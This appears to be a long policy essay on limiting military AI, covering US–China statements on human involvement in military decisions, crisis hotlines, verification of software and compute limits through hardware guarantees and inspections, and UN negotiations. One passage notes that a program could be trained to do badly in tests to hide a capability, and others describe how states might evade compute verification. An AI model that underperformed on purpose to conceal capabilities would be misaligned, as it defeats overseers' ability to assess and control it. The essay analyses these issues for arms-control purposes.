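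Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives both versions.

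The broader version would cover a drone that chooses its own target in a small skirmish, while the narrower one might not. Bessent didn't say what makes an operation "major". "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute is involved in every strike but may not control any of them. Both versions do cover conventional operations, which the Lima statement left out.

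China has not publicly described the understanding in the same way. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports a general call from Xi for the two countries to strengthen communication about AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It mentions no agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

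The two governments' accounts have differed before. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House claimed agreement on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons after the Beijing summit in May 2026, but Chinese statements confirmed neither claim. Until Beijing confirms the Shenzhen understanding, other states should treat it as Washington's account of a conversation. The understanding may still have some value. If Bessent is right about what Xi said, Chinese officials know that their leader accepted the principle, and American officials can raise it in more specific cases.

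Both governments also say they are building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", and in Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for it. They use the phrase to describe their relations in general, including trade, and it implies no particular restraint on nuclear forces.

Unofficial talks could supply some of the missing definitions. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The group has published a glossary of AI terms, which helps because two governments can hardly limit "autonomous" operations if each uses the word differently. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, by an American and a Chinese author, proposes steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Experts can speak fairly freely in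 such talks because the talks can't bind either government. Some participants may later take government jobs and bring the ideas with them.

### Will anyone answer?

American officials have often found hotlines to China useless in crises. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, and the American ambassador complained that it was hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

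This may be policy as much as disorganisation. Some Chinese experts compare crisis hotlines to seat belts for a speeding driver. They argue that if the United States knows it can always explain an incident away, it will send more ships and aircraft close to China. The argument has some force when a government takes risks on purpose, but it is much weaker when a drone malfunctions, because China deploys drones too and will sometimes need to explain a malfunction of its own.

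A hotline between leaders is also unsuitable for many incidents. A defence minister who takes a call about a drone collision may have to wait hours for his own navy's report, and he may not want to speak before he knows what the president thinks. Officers at the scene could exchange an agreed set of facts, such as the drone's position and last instructions, without asking for political approval. Regular practice would also help. Operators in Washington and Moscow tested the original hotline every hour, so they would quickly have recognised a failure as a technical fault and not mistaken it for a decision to stay silent.

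### Hidden software and false excuses

In many incidents, a rival can judge a drone by what it did, such as whether it kept its distance, stayed out of a closed area or fired first. Rules about such behaviour can work even though nobody can tell how autonomous a drone is by looking at it, and its owner can change the program overnight. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked similarly, since its rules concerned what ships did and nobody had to inspect a captain's orders. Promises about who or what makes a decision inside a command centre can't be checked this way, because no outward behaviour reveals whether a state is keeping them.

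A state could also attack or harass a rival and then blame the software. If the agreement in the example above required only a phone call, an attacker could make the call as easily as an innocent owner, so p would stay at 0.31. The withdrawal lowered p to 0.05 because an attacker could not fake it without giving up the drones it needed. An agreement should therefore require a step that would hamper an attacker more than an honest owner, such as grounding every drone of the same type until engineers have found the fault.

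The parties could also agree that each state is responsible for what its drones do, intended or not, and must pay for any damage, so that falsely claiming an accident would save it no money. But compensation has to stay modest, or the owner of a faulty drone will be tempted to deny everything, as Russia did in 2023. Annual meetings like those between the US and Soviet navies during the Cold War would help to reveal patterns of incidents. One collision near a rival's submarine base might be an accident, but a fourth within a year would give the rival's officers good reason to doubt that software faults were to blame.

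### What disclosure gives away

Commanders reasonably worry that notifications will tell an enemy where to look. A navy that announces exactly where its drones will be may reveal what it is searching for, or where its own submarines are hiding. It can reduce this risk by naming a large area and a period of several days, which is enough to keep ships apart. It can also tell rivals how the drones will behave in an encounter, which they need to know, without revealing how well the drones can hear or see.

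Whether to share information about testing is a harder question. CNAS suggests that states publish how they test military AI, without the technical results, so that others have less reason to fear an accident or to rush their own systems into service. But a rival could use this information to build more reliable weapons, and a state must weigh that against the danger of facing unreliable ones. Which risk is greater depends on the system. A navy may benefit when its enemy's torpedoes fail, as Japan's navy did in 1942 when American torpedoes were faulty. But no country gains from a fault in its rival's nuclear warning software, because missiles launched by mistake would be aimed at it, so helping the rival test that software better also protects the country that helps.

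## Can a promise about military software be checked?

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A state has a fair chance of finding out whether a rival is running a huge AI training project, but very little chance of finding a small program inside a rival's missile or command post.

Without verification, a state that keeps its promise has to fear that it is the only one doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from, cheating raises a side's payoff from 3 to 4 and leaves the honest side with 0. If the honest side has a probability q of discovering the cheating in time to join the race, so that both end up with 2, the cheater expects 4 − 2q and the honest side expects 2q. The cheater then does worse than if it had kept its promise once q exceeds 0.5. Even imperfect checks therefore reduce both the gain from cheating and the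 risk of being honest.

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". This standard is lower than catching every violation, but it is still hard to meet for software, which a state can change in minutes.

### Openness that helps an attacker

States seldom let inspectors look everywhere, though doing so could in principle solve the problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. An inspection has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage. Inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides keep arming, even though a deal would leave both better off.

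Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Coe and Vaynman, it had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered only weapons each side could monitor on its own.

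Coe and Vaynman's model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each period, secret arming costs k and has a chance λ of succeeding. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the watching state notices the attempt with probability τ. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with its position after detection and punishment. S is the total saving from the deal, which the watching state can use to reward compliance. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

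(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward at stake multiplied by the chance of exposure, which includes λ because a successful build-up also becomes visible. With λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 80 and k = 1, the watching state must detect at least 28 per cent of attempts. If satellites and spies detect only 15 per cent, the deal needs inspectors, which puts every party's secrets at risk, including the cheater's.

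Software makes both halves of the problem worse. The model assumes that λ is small because a state normally needs a long time to build a new force, but a state that has already written a forbidden program can install it overnight. If λ is 0.3 in the same example, a state gains by cheating even when the other side notices every attempt. Software secrets are also easier for an inspector to take, because a copied AI model works as well as the original. Someone who has studied a warning program may also learn which signals would fool it.

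### Three promises and six methods

The severity of the trade-off depends on the promise. A state might promise that a person makes a certain decision, that a system lacks a certain capability, or that its large-scale AI computing stays within agreed limits. The table compares how six methods could help check each kind of promise.

| Method | A person takes the decision | A system lacks a capability | Large-scale computing stays within limits |
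|---|---|---|---|
| Watching procedures and exercises | Shows how a crew behaved that day | Shows what a system did, not what it could do | Little use |
| Logs | Show how long officers took, if genuine | Show past use only | Useful if they account for all the chips' time |
| Controlled inspection | Can trace a firing command to a person's console | Better for hardware than for software | Good for known data centres |
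| Guarantees built into chips | Speculative | Speculative | Promising but immature |
| Data-centre monitoring | Almost no use | May reveal a large training project | Strong for known sites |
| Intelligence collection | Occasional, and hard to confirm | Occasional, and hard to confirm | Good for finding hidden sites |

### Checking that a person decides

Inspectors first need to know what they are checking. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that states still have no shared definitions of "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" or "meaningful human control". An agreement would have to replace these phrases with a procedure that inspectors could observe. For instance, it might require an officer to compare two separate displays and wait three minutes before passing on an alarm.

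A rival's officers could watch an exercise and time the crew. They would learn whether the procedure exists and whether people can carry it out, but a crew that knows it is being watched will follow the rules. The officers also couldn't see how much the crew relies on the software. As *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) points out, a leader who knows only what the software reports is still technically in the loop.

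Logs also cover ordinary days, so they would show if officers were approving every recommendation within two seconds, without really reviewing them. A state could keep its logs private at first by putting each day's log through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and giving its rival only the string. Changing one word of the log would produce a completely different string, so the rival could detect any changes if the state opened the log after an incident. But the string can't show whether the log was accurate to begin with, and disclosing an accurate log would show an attacker how quickly the crews react.

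For weapons such as drones, Mittelsteadt proposes opening only part of the machine to inspectors. The parts that release the weapon form a "verification zone", where inspectors may read the code and trace the wiring. Everything else, including the operating system, stays closed in "quarantine zones", and inspectors assume that it contains AI. They then check where firing commands can come from. AI can't fire the weapon if commands can come only from a person's console, but it might be able to if they can also come from a closed zone. A physical gap in the wiring can separate the zones, or a small, readable piece of software can filter what passes between them, letting a navigation program send coordinates but blocking any order to fire.

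This is a clever answer to the secrecy problem, since the owner can keep its best technology out of the zone that inspectors see. Existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide this way, so engineers would probably have to build the zones into new weapons. The method also does little for a missile-warning centre, where the danger is that an officer gets a mistaken report from the software, which a checkpoint on firing doesn't prevent.

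Spies and defectors may fill some of the gaps, but slowly. Outsiders learned the first details of Perimeter nine years after the Soviet Union tested it.

### Checking that a capability is missing

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what they need to know. The 1987 INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are trying to work out what a model does from its internal workings, but their methods don't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

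Testing has a similar weakness. A test can show that a program is able to track submarines but can't rule it out, because the developers may have trained the program to do badly in tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls this a very difficult open problem. A military exercise is even weaker evidence, since the software's owner chooses what to show.

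Inspectors could instead look for the specialised chips that run AI quickly. This reveals less than reading code, and it might work for a large autonomous vehicle that has to process a lot of data at once. Mittelsteadt concedes that ordinary processors may be enough for a small drone, so the absence of an AI chip is weak evidence that the drone doesn't use AI.

Even a thorough inspection is soon out of date. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new hash on later visits. A device on the weapon could regularly compute and broadcast the hash, or a sensor could detect changes in the radiation that the computer emits as it runs. These methods detect changes without exposing the code. But armed forces won't want a drone to broadcast anything while it is hiding, and legitimate updates also change the hash. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target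 for new models, inspectors would have to keep repeating their work.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that any agreement limiting military AI would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellite images could show a country building silos and submarines, but they can't show what software a computer is running. Inspectors on site would have to see the code actually running, and a determined cheat could disguise its purpose. The conclusion seems right for a promise that some capability is missing, but it is too sweeping for all military AI, because inspectors can check some wiring without reading all the code and very large computing projects are hard to hide.

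### Checking large-scale computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. To check such projects, inspectors must confirm that the computing a state declares is what the state claims it is, and that the state has no undeclared computing elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence:

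1. Security features inside the chips record what they do.
2. Devices on the network cables read the data passing between chips.
3. Sensors measure physical signs such as power use, and inspectors compare these with the declared work.
4. Whistleblower programmes give staff a safe way to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies search for hidden sites and secret projects.

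The last three methods need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The first three could be more precise than these, but a state could probably still evade them until engineers solve several open problems. For example, it might design a program to pass when inspectors rerun only part of it.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Relying on inspections makes access more important, and Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse it. Even when states accept strong inspection rights, they sometimes don't use them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a search of almost any site in another member's territory, but no member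 did so in the convention's first 25 years.

Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that Fujimoto and Benz propose, among other measures, tracking how much computing each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors account for nuclear material. Limiting only military projects would leave civilian research alone, which matters because states don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of a technology, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes. But the same data centre can train both a shopping assistant and a targeting program, so inspectors who looked only at declared military sites would miss a targeting program trained elsewhere.

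### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed addition to AI chips that would let their owner prove claims about how it used the chips without revealing the details. It is meant to weaken the trade-off between transparency and security by having a device, rather than a foreign official, inspect the code and data.

The proposal's two main parts are a small "guarantee processor" that monitors the AI chip and a secure enclosure around both that detects tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls the strongest design an "interlock". In this design, all data entering or leaving the chip passes through a part that the guarantee processor controls. The processor can also use data from the chip's memory, instructions, power use and operation counts. It could recompute a random sample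 of results to check that the chip did the work its owner declared.

The clearest example is counting the operations that go into training a model. A large run spreads over many chips, so each one must keep track of work done elsewhere:

1. The owner switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each counter starts at zero.
2. Each chip's interlock keeps a list of every chip that has contributed to its data, with the number of operations each has performed.
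3. When a chip sends data to another, its interlock attaches the list.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own list and, for chips already there, keeps the higher figure.

A list with a separate entry for each chip's work prevents double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total could reach 5,000 by counting the first chip's work twice, while the list would give the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the data such chips normally exchange.

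A cheat might split a large training run into several small ones and feed the results of each into the next, disguised as ordinary training data. Auditors could inspect samples of incoming data, or the system could hold back large amounts of it for a time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that reaching 10^27 operations by chaining runs would take at least 30 months if each run were limited to 10^26 operations and the delay were three months.

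At the end, the guarantee processor issues a cryptographically signed certificate. Another state would learn, for example, that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but not the exact number, the data or the design. The owner could still refuse to provide a certificate, but that would arouse suspicion.

The device could also enforce a rule, such as blocking any run above the limit unless several governments had approved it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they receive an authorised update about every three months. A set number of governments would have to sign each update, so no single government could change the rules. Visible traces of tampering are enough for a promise about the past, but a promise about the future needs an enclosure that destroys the chip when somebody breaks in. Otherwise, the owner could remove the guarantee processor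 when it decided to cheat.

Rivals would have to trust the design, the factory, the enclosure and whoever holds the signing keys. They would also need a reliable register of chips, since the device reveals nothing about chips that lack it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose publishing the designs and taking apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match. If two blocs still distrusted each other, each could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. That would guard against hidden back doors, but either bloc might be able to shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers.

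When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, many of the components existed but the full system did not. Nvidia had an early version of software that could certify what ran on a single server, and a flexHEG prototype measured power use. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that building the hardware into new AI chips and waiting for those chips to replace older ones at the frontier would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when manufacturers began serious work. Devices added to existing chips could be deployed sooner but would be easier to defeat. Ammann and Dalrymple call for a dedicated, publicly backed research programme in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

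The enclosure is the biggest worry. Petrie and Aarne think governments can probably break into the best ones available, though nobody knows what this would cost per chip. An agreement between nuclear powers can't rest on such a device alone. The device could still make cheating slower and more expensive, and inspectors could visit to look for damaged enclosures.

### Why a small model on a weapon escapes

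Large training runs are easier to check because even a secret one needs thousands of chips from a few manufacturers, a building with an enormous power supply, and staff who may talk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that rivals can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects for this reason, but that this could change.

Random checks are also more likely to expose a large violation than a small one. Aarne and Petrie calculate that if inspectors took apart one chip in every 1,000, a state with 1,000 altered chips would have a 63 per cent chance of being caught, while a state with 10 would have a 1 per cent chance. Ten chips are far too few to train a leading model but could be plenty to run a finished one.

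A program that recognises missile launchers in photographs may need so little computing that no plausible limit would cover it. Once trained, it fits on a memory card. Better methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given result. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help whoever has the most chips, so limits on the largest projects would still cover the most powerful models. That is a reasonable answer to worries about superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about nuclear forces, because a modest program used in the wrong place could be more dangerous than a far more capable one in a laboratory.

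Putting guarantee processors in the weapons themselves wouldn't easily close the gap. Aarne and Petrie call the idea "quite speculative", because nobody knows how to stop a state from replacing the restricted chip with an ordinary one when war begins. To confirm that the chip couldn't be replaced, a rival would have to examine how it connects to the rest of the weapon, which brings back the original problem of secrecy.

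### How many inspections are enough?

Suppose each inspection has a chance d of catching a cheat, and each result is independent of the others. After n inspections, the chance of having caught it at least once is

1 − (1 − d)^n

Suppose a state gains 40 units from cheating if nobody finds out and loses 60 if somebody does. Cheating stops being worthwhile on average when the overall chance of detection reaches 40/(40 + 60), or 40 per cent. A heavier penalty would lower that threshold.

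| Chance of detection per inspection | After 3 inspections | After 10 inspections | Inspections needed to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 89% | 3 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 10 |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 51 |

Three good inspections thus achieve as much as ten mediocre ones. Needing fewer inspections matters because each one also exposes secrets. If the agreement is worth 15 to an honest state and each inspection reduces that value by 2 through lost secrecy, the state will accept no more than seven. The agreement then works with the 20 per cent method but fails with the other two. This example illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off and shows why a method that finds more while revealing less, as flexHEGs are meant to, could make a deal possible where extra visits would not.

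The formula overstates the chance of catching a cheat because it treats inspections as independent, which real ones rarely are. A trick that fools inspectors once may fool them every time. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the cheat has such a trick, and that each inspection otherwise has a 20 per cent chance of catching the cheat. The number of inspections needed rises from three to eight, which is more than the honest state will accept. If the chance of such a trick is 60 per cent or more, no number is enough. Inspectors therefore gain more from adding a different kind of evidence, such as interviews or power readings, than from repeating the same inspection.

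More inspections also produce more false accusations. If each inspection has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a violation, ten independent inspections of an honest state have an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one false report. The parties need a way to investigate a suspicious result before anyone retaliates, or verification could set off the race it was meant to prevent.

### What no inspector can see

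No method can show whether an officer who approves a recommendation has really thought about it. Timed procedures and practice with false alarms make independent judgement more likely, but an inspector can confirm only that the officer had the opportunity to exercise it. No one can prove that a program doesn't exist, either. A state could pass every inspection with approved software and keep another version hidden on a disk, ready to install in a crisis, when the state is least likely to admit inspectors.

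A rival can guard against this by asking for limits that don't depend on the software. If a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, no program can launch them within minutes, and inspectors can put seals on the storage site and count what is inside. A switch that someone must close by hand before a missile can receive a launch order would also stop a program from launching it, although a rival would need closer access to confirm that the switch had no bypass. A state that fears a surprise attack will find such limits hard to accept because they slow its own retaliation. But they take hours or days to undo, often visibly, which gives the other side warning that inspecting software can't provide.

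## What would lead the major military powers to accept limits?

Even a limit that inspectors can check has no effect until the strongest military powers agree to it. In December 2025 the United States and Russia voted against three UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI, and China abstained on two of them. The reasons these governments gave and the history of arms control suggest which limits they might accept and what it would take to persuade them.

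### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. Its 128 member states decide everything by consensus. Since 2014 they have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. An expert group finished a report on them in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then asked the convention's review conference to start those negotiations. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to one.

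The conference ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 "elaborating" an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a treaty campaigner's account of the last night, at about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The conference president, Julien Thöni, also said that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

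The United States said it preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited its earlier paper calling for a balance between humanitarian concerns and states' defence interests. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) lists Israel as another opponent of binding rules. China has for years supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition covers only weapons that nobody can switch off and that change their behaviour beyond what people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by accepting the ban.

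A treaty on autonomous weapons would affect nuclear forces only indirectly. It might restrict armed drones that hunt submarines, but it would not cover software used to warn a president of incoming missiles.

### The General Assembly votes

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on these subjects aren't legally binding. Disarmament resolutions go to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

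| Subject | First Committee, 6 November 2025 | Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | Opponents in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI in general | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

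The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the final votes. Support for action on autonomous weapons has barely changed. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports a First Committee vote of 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour in 2026.

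The United States had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its explanation that it changed sides because the text might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution it opposed did little more than arrange a three-day exchange of views. The United States objected to where the process might lead, so a milder text would probably not have won its vote.

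The vote on nuclear command is more revealing, because Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In resolution 80/23, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying so. The three governments said the text left out the benefits AI could bring to these systems, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. China abstained for similar reasons. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. Pakistan also abstained, saying the text failed to address risks outside nuclear command and differences in how much nuclear states disclose.

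These governments objected to the resolution's wider scope, the forum and the pressure to disclose, but none argued for letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. A narrower text, negotiated among the nuclear powers, would at least address their stated objections. The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, so these governments will have to keep explaining their position.

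### Voluntary declarations

States have also been inconsistent about non-binding commitments. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The first version included a provision on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version, released in November 2023, left it out.

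The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), begun by the Netherlands and South Korea, have lost the support of both leading AI powers. China and the United States endorsed the first summit's call to action in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states backed a blueprint that mentioned human control over nuclear use, but China did not back it. In A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the outcome document, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

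The newest effort requires even less of governments. In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) announced a forum on military AI and a set of voluntary guidelines for companies. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that all five major nuclear powers have paid towards the institute's new AI centre. Contributing costs them little and commits them to nothing, but it gives their officials a place to work on the shared definitions that any later limit would need.

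### When rivals have accepted limits before

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed many earlier attempts to restrict weapons for their CNAS report *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022). They found that states are more willing to accept a limit if the weapon has little military value or seems especially cruel or destabilising. Whether the limit holds depends on how clear it is, whether states can detect and respond to cheating, and how many must take part.

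Poison gas illustrates several of these conditions. Britain and Germany both had large stocks in the Second World War, but neither used gas against the other in battle. Masks had reduced its value against trained troops, each side could retaliate, and "no gas" was an unambiguous rule. Italy had used gas against Ethiopia, and Japan used it against China, neither of which could retaliate in kind. Restraint over bombing cities was much more fragile because it depended on what counted as a military target. German bombers hit central London in August 1940, apparently by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin the following night.

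An agreement that once worked can fail because it binds too few countries. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles, but bound only the United States, the Soviet Union and the Soviet successor states. When the United States withdrew in 2019, citing a Russian missile that broke the treaty, China, which had never joined, had already built hundreds of missiles with the banned ranges.

In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear history. The first is that states can slow or avoid races to build useful weapons. The second is that small groups of experts can help make agreements possible. In 1967 Robert McNamara tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would drive an arms race, but Kosygin thought it absurd to object to defence. American and Soviet scientists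 discussed the argument for years in private meetings, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. Maas's third lesson is that complex systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, so an accident can happen even if everyone keeps the agreement.

### Which uses of AI fit these conditions?

Some uses of AI meet most of these conditions and others meet almost none.

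| Use | Military value | Clarity of a limit | Exposure and reciprocity | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic nuclear launch | Low for states with secure forces | Good, if a person must give the order | Cheating is hard to see, but gains a secure state little | Nine |
| Nuclear-armed aircraft and submarines without crews | Low so far | Good | Rivals might spot them and could build their own | Nine |
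| Tracking missile submarines | High | Poor, since the same sensors find attack submarines | Patrols are partly visible, but navies are very unequal | A few |
| Nuclear warning and advice software | Rising | Poor | Almost invisible | Nine |
| Target recognition in conventional weapons | Very high | Poor | Almost invisible | Dozens, plus armed groups |

Target recognition is the hardest AI capability to limit. It lets a drone finish its attack after an enemy has jammed its radio link, and armies in a long war won't give that up. Making a nuclear agreement depend on rules for such drones could delay it for decades.

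Automatic nuclear launch is the best candidate for a limit. Most nuclear-armed states gain little from it, only nine states have to agree, and a rule that a person must give the launch order is about as simple as "no gas". The limit would be weakest for insecure states such as North Korea and Pakistan, which have the most reason to want automatic launch.

Warning and advice software may become harder to limit each year. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command said AI was "now integral" to its work analysing large streams of data (Arms Control Association, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). A tool becomes more valuable to a command once staff have been reorganised around it. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army depended on them. States may still be able to limit software that recommends nuclear options before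 militaries depend on it, but it is largely too late to do the same for software that sorts intelligence.

A government needs an inducement to accept a mutual ban when it values the capability it would give up more than its rival's restraint. As a rough illustration, suppose it values that restraint at 30 units. If the ban covers an automatic launch system worth 2 units to the government, it gains without any inducement. If the ban covers better target recognition worth 50, it needs an inducement worth at least 20. If it also thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the rival will comply, the rival's restraint is worth 15 to it on average, and the inducement must be worth at least 35. Inducements are therefore most useful for limits between these extremes, and better verification reduces the inducement needed.

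### Sharing safety technology

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from detonating without a code. American officials had good reason to want the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit American cities. They described the idea publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy it, and the Soviet Union developed its own versions.

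Later attempts to share met more difficulties. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, but did not share its own weapon locks. American lawyers worried about treaty obligations and secrecy, and Pakistani officers suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden off-switch. Exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories in the 1990s ended after Congress investigated Chinese spying. Sharing a principle seems easier than sharing a device, because the recipient can build its own version and know what is inside.

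A major military power could publish ways of testing AI warning software, collections of past false alarms, and training methods that help officers question the software's output. This would cost little money but might expose how the country's own systems fail. To avoid that, it could publish errors made by old programs or by programs built for the purpose. The offer would be easy to believe because the recipient could try the tests itself, and the recipient wouldn't have to promise anything in return.

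This help also does little to reward threats, because a reckless state would receive a safer warning system, which it can't use to attack anyone. The harder problem is that safety can make a dangerous posture more attractive. Reliable locks let a state spread its weapons more widely, and in the race models, two rivals may switch to an advanced system once it becomes somewhat safer. Countries should therefore share what helps officers catch errors before they share anything that makes automatic launch more dependable.

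### Computing power and AI benefits

A state that leads in AI could offer a rival computing power, or medicines and other discoveries made with AI, if the rival accepts limits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states made a similar exchange, giving up nuclear weapons in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology. But technology supplied for peaceful use can be diverted to weapons. India used a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974, which it called peaceful. Advanced chips carry the same risk, since a rival could use them to train targeting software as well as to design drugs.

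Giving a state remote access to chips is safer for the provider than delivering them, because the provider can cut off access. Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking a limit and receives benefits worth 60 for accepting it. If it gets everything at the start, it can keep the 60 and break the limit for another 10. If it receives 12 instalments of 5, it would lose 30 by breaking the limit after the sixth, so it complies. The incentive fails only when one instalment remains, because the state would then lose 5 and gain 10. Continuing access avoids this problem because it has no last instalment.

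The recipient also has reasons to doubt the offer. A government that relied on rented American computing would expect Washington to threaten to switch it off in an unrelated dispute, and would never run sensitive military work on it. Finished goods, such as a vaccine or a better battery design, make a more believable offer because the provider can't take them back. But for the same reason, they give the recipient little reason to keep its promise later.

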